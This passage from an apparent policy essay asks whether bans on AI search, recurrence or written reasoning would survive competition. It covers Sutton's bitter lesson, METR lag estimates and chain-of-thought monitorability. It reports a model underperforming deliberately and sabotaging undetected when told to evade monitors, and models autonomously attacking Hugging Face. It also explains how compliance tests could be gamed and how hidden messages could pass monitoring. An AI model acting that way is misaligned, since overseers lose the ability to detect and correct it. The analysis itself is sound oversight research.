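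In notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen expected growth in computation per unit of cost to slow only gradually, with perhaps another factor of a million over the next few decades, but he disputed Sutton's account of chess. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon leave the file by capturing something.

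Nielsen guesses, without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue if it had run on 1997 computers. He thinks Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win is no help in predicting the next five or ten years. That makes the effect of a ban hard to estimate, because a restricted system could stay competitive for a long time before it fell behind.

Another weakness is that Sutton picked four fields in which the outcome was already known. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, remarks that the lesson becomes clear only in hindsight. Nielsen gives counterexamples. Better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster hardware has, and programmers still write operating systems by hand. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies mainly where human knowledge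 is weak or hard to express mathematically. In simulations of particle physics and molecules, building known symmetries into a network has helped a great deal.

Broader studies partly address the objection that Sutton picked examples that favor his argument. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* describes a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. It also describes reinforcement learning experiments in which general methods for stabilizing training helped more than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. Both support Sutton's preference for general methods, but neither compares networks that search internally with networks that don't.

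### Sutton on language models

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked Sutton whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another method that relied on human knowledge and lost out.

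Patel suggested that developers could start from a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He still thought learning and search had "won the day" over the previous decades, but he described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

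In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that a system that teaches itself could in principle find better ones, including continuous computations, by "learning how to think from experience". This argument comes closer than the 2019 essay to recommending learned internal reasoning. It mostly concerns the third restriction, because continuous thoughts that last for many steps would need a hidden channel from one pass to the next.

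In May 2026, Sutton was still undecided about whether something would supersede language models. "We just have to see," he said, as quoted in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton's alternative is OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design in which the agent sets itself subproblems, learns a way to solve each one (an option), and learns a model that predicts where each option leads. Hu (2026) explains in the Chinese news report *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* that this would let the agent plan in large steps. The model should be able to predict, for example, whether taking a particular job would make someone happy.

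Sutton's OaK architecture would plan, but people might write the planning procedure. The Tech reports that Sutton imagines the core architecture taking about five pages of code. If that code includes the planner, training would supply only the model and the options, and the search would be external to the networks. Sutton can't yet show OaK working at scale, because it depends on networks that keep learning without losing what they already know.

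In another 2026 speech, Sutton argued that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he finds this process in evolution, planning, search and reinforcement learning. Together, the three steps amount to search. Sutton thinks language models without evaluation can't make real discoveries, but he credits AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code with making them.

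A person, a proof checker or a test of the program can evaluate the results. Sutton's argument therefore implies that banning all search would prevent discovery, but banning only search within a single pass would not, as long as something else could test the results.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Language models, which begin by learning from human text, have since proved the Unique Games Conjecture and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. This counts somewhat against Sutton's expectation that starting from human text leads to a dead end. However, he had partly exempted mathematics. In the interview with Patel, he called it "more like standard planning", because a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas it must learn about the physical world from experience. Patel later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected language models to reach artificial general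 intelligence first, and that the successors they built would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

The successful models combine human text with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so they are closer to Nielsen's hybrids than to either pure approach. Their success supports the claim that search and learning are powerful when developers can use a lot of computation. It doesn't show which of the two contributed more, or whether any of the search had to happen within a forward pass.

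The lesson might also apply to search programs. A hand-written tree search contains human knowledge about how to solve problems, so a general learning method might eventually replace it with something better. A ban on learned search would then reduce capability even for developers who could still write search programs. Results from the Mathematical Olympiad fit this pattern. AlphaProof used tree search in 2024, and language models reasoning in prose did better a year later. Those models reasoned over many passes, though, so their success is more relevant to the second restriction than to the fourth.

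Learned search has replaced hand-written search in some fields but has so far worked alongside it in others. In chess, Leela's networks have learned some look-ahead, but the engine still uses a hand-written tree search in competition and is hundreds of Elo points weaker without it. AlphaEvolve also relies on a hand-written procedure for selecting programs.

### What a historical induction can support

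Sutton's history gives a reason to expect that a restriction will reduce capability if it stops a system from making good use of extra computation, and that the loss will grow as computation gets cheaper. This applies most clearly to the first two restrictions, because separate attempts and longer chains of thought are the main ways to use more computation on a hard question. It applies to the third if developers learn to make good use of recurrence. The history provides little evidence about the fourth, because none of Sutton's cases compares a network that searches internally with an equally well-trained one that doesn't.

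The history doesn't show how much capability neural networks would lose if they were denied internal search and planning. Sutton says that general methods win "by a large margin", but he doesn't measure the margin or say how long they take to win. His cases also compare whole research programmes, which differed in hardware, data and staff as well as in their use of search. Estimating the loss in Elo points, training compute or years of lag requires experiments that change only this restriction.

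## Whether a restriction would survive competition

A ban on internal search protects people only while developers comply with it. A developer whose rivals allow it may fall further behind the longer it complies, so it will probably comply only if it gets enough in return.

### When a developer keeps a restriction

A simple model makes this trade-off explicit. Let C be the lag, in years, that a restriction imposes on a developer. Let S be the safety benefit to that developer, such as fewer damaging incidents, and R the reward it gets from customers or the law. Both S and R are in years too, meaning the lead the developer would give up to have them. Rivals that accept the same restriction also slow down, which cancels part of the lag. If a share q of the competition accepts it, the cancelled part is qC, and the developer keeps the restriction as long as

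C < S + R + qC, which means q > 1 − (S + R)/C.

Suppose S and R together offset a delay of six months. A restriction that delays a developer by three months then survives even if every rival ignores it, but one that causes a two-year delay survives only if more than three quarters of the competition accepts it too.

S includes only the benefit to the developer. If an AI system pursues the wrong objective and causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people, so a developer may drop a restriction that society would want it to keep. The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because a single strong rival outside an agreement can matter more than its share of the competition suggests.

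*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they have high trust that the others will cooperate, they gain a lot if all cooperate (shared upside), they lose a lot if none do (shared downside), they lose little if they cooperate alone (low exposure), and they gain little if they alone don't cooperate (low advantage). In the model above, trust determines the developer's estimate of q, and a small C means both low exposure and low advantage.

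They also recommend correcting beliefs that make cooperation harder, such as that companies can safely ignore security risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. But accurate information can also make restraint less likely. A developer that expected a ban on search to set it back three months would be less willing to keep the ban if it learned that the delay would be three years.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect a large C. It discusses a different restriction, which would confine AI systems to tasks such as classification and prediction and leave every action to people. Gwern argues that such "tool AIs" would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn. Part of this argument also applies to search, because deciding what to compute next is a kind of action, and a system that learns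 to decide well gets more from the same hardware.

One objection is that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which doesn't require it to act. Tools and agents could then specialize instead of competing. Developers have since combined the two by training models first to predict text and then to act. The market has moved towards agents, as Gwern expected. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes reasoning models that operate computers and carry out research projects as a rapidly growing part of the economy.

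### Converting lost performance into lag

Tests of direct answering give a rough estimate of C for a ban on written reasoning. In late 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics without writing anything down. The lag is the time since a model allowed to write out its reasoning first reached 3.5 minutes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated time horizons for models released since 2019. A model's horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages their successful times. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

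In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured some models. The table combines both sets of results with release dates from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original series.

| Model | Release | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
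| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

On both sets of tasks, GPT-4 was the first of these models to reach a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached the same horizon without written reasoning in November 2025, a lag of about 2.7 years. The confidence interval for GPT-4 on the enlarged set runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. If GPT-4's true horizon was near the bottom of that range, the first model to reach 3.5 minutes may have been GPT-4o, which would make the lag 1.5 years.

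This estimate gives only an order of magnitude, because the tasks differ. Greenblatt used competition mathematics, while METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar growth rates but different horizons. METR also got its human times mostly by timing people, whereas Greenblatt had a model estimate them. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, after publishing these figures. Even so, the lag is probably a matter of years, not months or decades. The estimate from the 907 competition problems is similar, at 2.8 to 3.6 years.

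If S and R are again worth six months, a lag of 2.7 years means that more than four fifths of the competition would have to accept the ban. The lag may also be growing. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon for direct answers doubles every nine months, while the horizon in METR's main series has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At those rates, a year of progress in direct answering equals about 175 days of progress at the frontier, so the lag grows by roughly half a year every year.

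Newer models may have changed this trend. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). Faster progress in direct answering would reduce the lag caused by a ban on written reasoning. But if Astra can do this because it runs some of its layers repeatedly, a ban on recurrence would remove the ability.

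The lag from a ban on recurrence is even less certain. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. If so, a developer without loops would need 2 to 10 times as much compute. If developers' compute triples every year, that is a lag of 0.6 to 2.1 years. But Kahn doesn't name the studies behind this figure, and Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models predicted text slightly worse than ordinary ones with the same training compute. The lag could therefore be anywhere from zero to about two years. Nobody has the measurements to make even a rough estimate like this for a ban on look-ahead within a single pass.

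### How fast reasoning models spread

Other developers adopted written reasoning within months of OpenAI's release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. In July, the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cited reasoning models from four developers.

A developer that waited to adopt reasoning models would have fallen behind. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures of AI capability at about the time these models appeared. It warns that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because checkable answers make reinforcement learning easier. METR's series shows a similar change. Its doubling time is about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole but 89 days since 2024, although METR notes that the trend depends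 somewhat on the choice of tasks.

The speed of adoption shows how strongly developers respond to a large gain in capability. It is weaker evidence of whether they would give up such a gain for safety, because they didn't have to choose. A written chain of thought made models more capable and also let people read part of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring these chains can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final answers alone.

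### Why models still reason in readable text

Latent reasoning is a better test of restraint, because it might improve performance but would hide the reasoning. It has been available since at least 2024, when COCONUT appeared. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that plain English is an inefficient medium for a model's reasoning, and that some researchers expect competition to push companies away from it. But the leading models still seem to write out much of their reasoning in words.

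Developers have made only weak commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. About 40 researchers signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to build standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper did not ask anyone to rule out a design.

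OpenAI has also tried to follow a stricter rule since o1-preview. Pachocki writes that the company avoids training models on how their chains of thought look, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users partly to protect it from such training pressure. The restriction has lasted two years, but hiding the chain also helped OpenAI commercially by making it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

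Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

Astra tested the norm directly. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. Pachocki didn't deny this, but replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

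Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. In the model, this is a fall in q. Once one leading developer relaxes a restriction, every other developer gains less by keeping it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. The card doesn't attribute this to recurrence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model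 lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain. It expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, so readable reasoning could lose much of its value even if every developer kept using it.

Readable reasoning may have survived mainly because developers gave up little by keeping it. Earlier looped models offered no clear advantage at equal training compute, and designs that pass hidden states from one word to the next lose some of a transformer's parallelism in training. Fourteen months after Pachocki and others signed the position paper, OpenAI reportedly adopted recurrence when it promised cheaper performance. One would expect this if developers keep a safety norm only while they give up little by doing so.

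There is also some evidence that developers will give up some capability or compute for monitoring. If OpenAI did limit Astra's looping for safety reasons, it may have given up some capability, but it hasn't published what a deeper version could do. TNW also reports that the company has accepted a 20% compute overhead for monitoring its own systems. If that overhead applied to all its computing, and compute again tripled every year, the lag would be about two months. OpenAI might accept a longer one. But if S and R were worth only two months, a restriction that caused a 2.7-year lag would survive only if about 94% of the competition accepted it.

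In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral safety commitments to pause development. A developer that pauses alone can't count on rivals to slow down, so q may be close to zero, and the lag grows for as long as the pause lasts. A pause is a broader commitment than a restriction on how networks compute, but under the model, a unilateral ban on search that significantly reduced capability would probably face the same difficulty.

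A latent design with a large, published advantage would provide better evidence. If leading developers left it unused for a year or two, that would suggest they were willing to give up that advantage to keep reasoning readable. Rapid adoption would support the view that they had kept reasoning readable mainly because they lost little by doing so.

### Where a restriction could last

A restriction is most likely to last in narrow uses where search adds little. Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning improved answers to common-sense questions by only about one point on average. A company that sells a program for sorting customer messages might lose almost nothing by adopting the restriction, so it could survive without any agreement. But these uses are probably not the ones that worry safety researchers most, because sorting messages gives a system little opportunity to carry out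 a long plan.

For more capable systems, a joint commitment could raise q. Pachocki, a senior leader at OpenAI, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a set of safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Kokotajlo asked him to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. But Pachocki also thinks OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by automating AI research. He says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. That argument would still apply if some developers stayed outside the agreement.

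A law can increase R by imposing fines or controlling market access, and it can increase q by binding competitors at the same time. Current EU rules mostly require disclosure. According to TNW, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. The report covers the company's tests and safeguards and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Regulators can use it to examine part of a model's behaviour, but inputs and outputs reveal little about reasoning in hidden layers.

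Customers such as banks and hospitals might also pay for a system whose reasoning their staff can check after an accident. This kind of check proved valuable in July 2026, after several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. But Kahn also reports that many business customers are complaining about the price of the most advanced models, which gives developers a reason to adopt cheaper designs even if they are harder to monitor.

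This kind of demand could support a rule that keeps reasoning readable. It would give less support to a ban on look-ahead within a single pass, because a seller can't yet prove that its network complies.

### What an inspector can count

Companies that agree to a restriction need to know whether their competitors are following it. The most developed measure for this purpose is opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced along with an algorithm for calculating upper limits on it. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps that never passes through something people can read. Sheffield and colleagues later made the definition more precise. In their version, text counts as readable only under three conditions:

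1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people can understand.
2. Its vocabulary still consists of those familiar tokens, with no hidden states or invented symbols added.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other type of data, such as its own activations.

For a standard transformer, an earlier version of the proposal by Redwood Research gives the approximate depth as

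L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values each layer holds per token, n the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, as in the example of the cups. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all its layers twice doubles that to 10,320. Carrying hidden results through 1,000 tokens raises it to about 5 million.

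No openly released model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, so a limit on depth could separate current models from those that reason in hidden states over many tokens. It would be less effective against modest looping, because a looped model can have the same depth as an ordinary model with more layers.

The measure also has known gaps. A shallow model trained on the outputs of a deep one still counts as shallow, even though it might learn from the deep model how to hide messages in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought unreadable without changing its measured depth. The measure can also be too high, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high value comes from long chains of very small calculations. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition.

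An inspector needs inside access to use any such measure. Outsiders learned about Astra's recurrence from an anonymous source, and the main evidence that OpenAI had limited that recurrence was Pachocki's statement about GPT-4. To enforce a limit, an inspector would have to see the architecture and training method and confirm that the model in use is the one the company disclosed.

| Restriction | What an inspector could count | What could evade the count |
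|---|---|---|
| No external search | Network calls per answer | Several attempts within one long chain of thought |
| No written reasoning | Tokens written before the answer | Reasoning inside the answer or in commands to tools |
| No recurrence | Loops, and hidden values passed between tokens | Extra layers |
| No look-ahead within a pass | No known quantity | Any look-ahead that existing methods miss |

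Researchers can look for signs of planning in a network's activations, but no current test can confirm that a network doesn't search, because a test that finds no planning may have missed it. Even the detailed experiments on Leela left open whether it looks ahead or matches patterns.

A company could also get past an imperfect test by training several networks and releasing one that passes. Suppose a test detects search in 60% of the networks that use it. If a company trains ten searching networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. Even a company acting in good faith might do this by accident if it kept adjusting its training until a model passed.

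Regulators could instead limit how well a model performs when it answers directly. This would be easier to measure, but it would penalize networks that answer well from stored heuristics, even though the ban is meant to allow them. A capable model might also hide its ability, as Astra did when testers told it to evade monitoring.

A third possibility is to make networks too shallow to look ahead. The limit would have to be severe, because Leela's network looks ahead with only 15 layers, and feed-forward Sokoban agents also plan. It would probably remove other abilities too, since the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues solved far fewer puzzles with two layers than with 16. A rule that inspectors could enforce might therefore have a larger C than a ban on look-ahead alone, so more rivals would have to accept it.

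Without a test for compliance, companies also find it hard to trust each other. A developer that suspects its rivals of cheating will lower its estimate of q, and the rivals can't prove that they comply. The developer can't be sure that its own network complies either.
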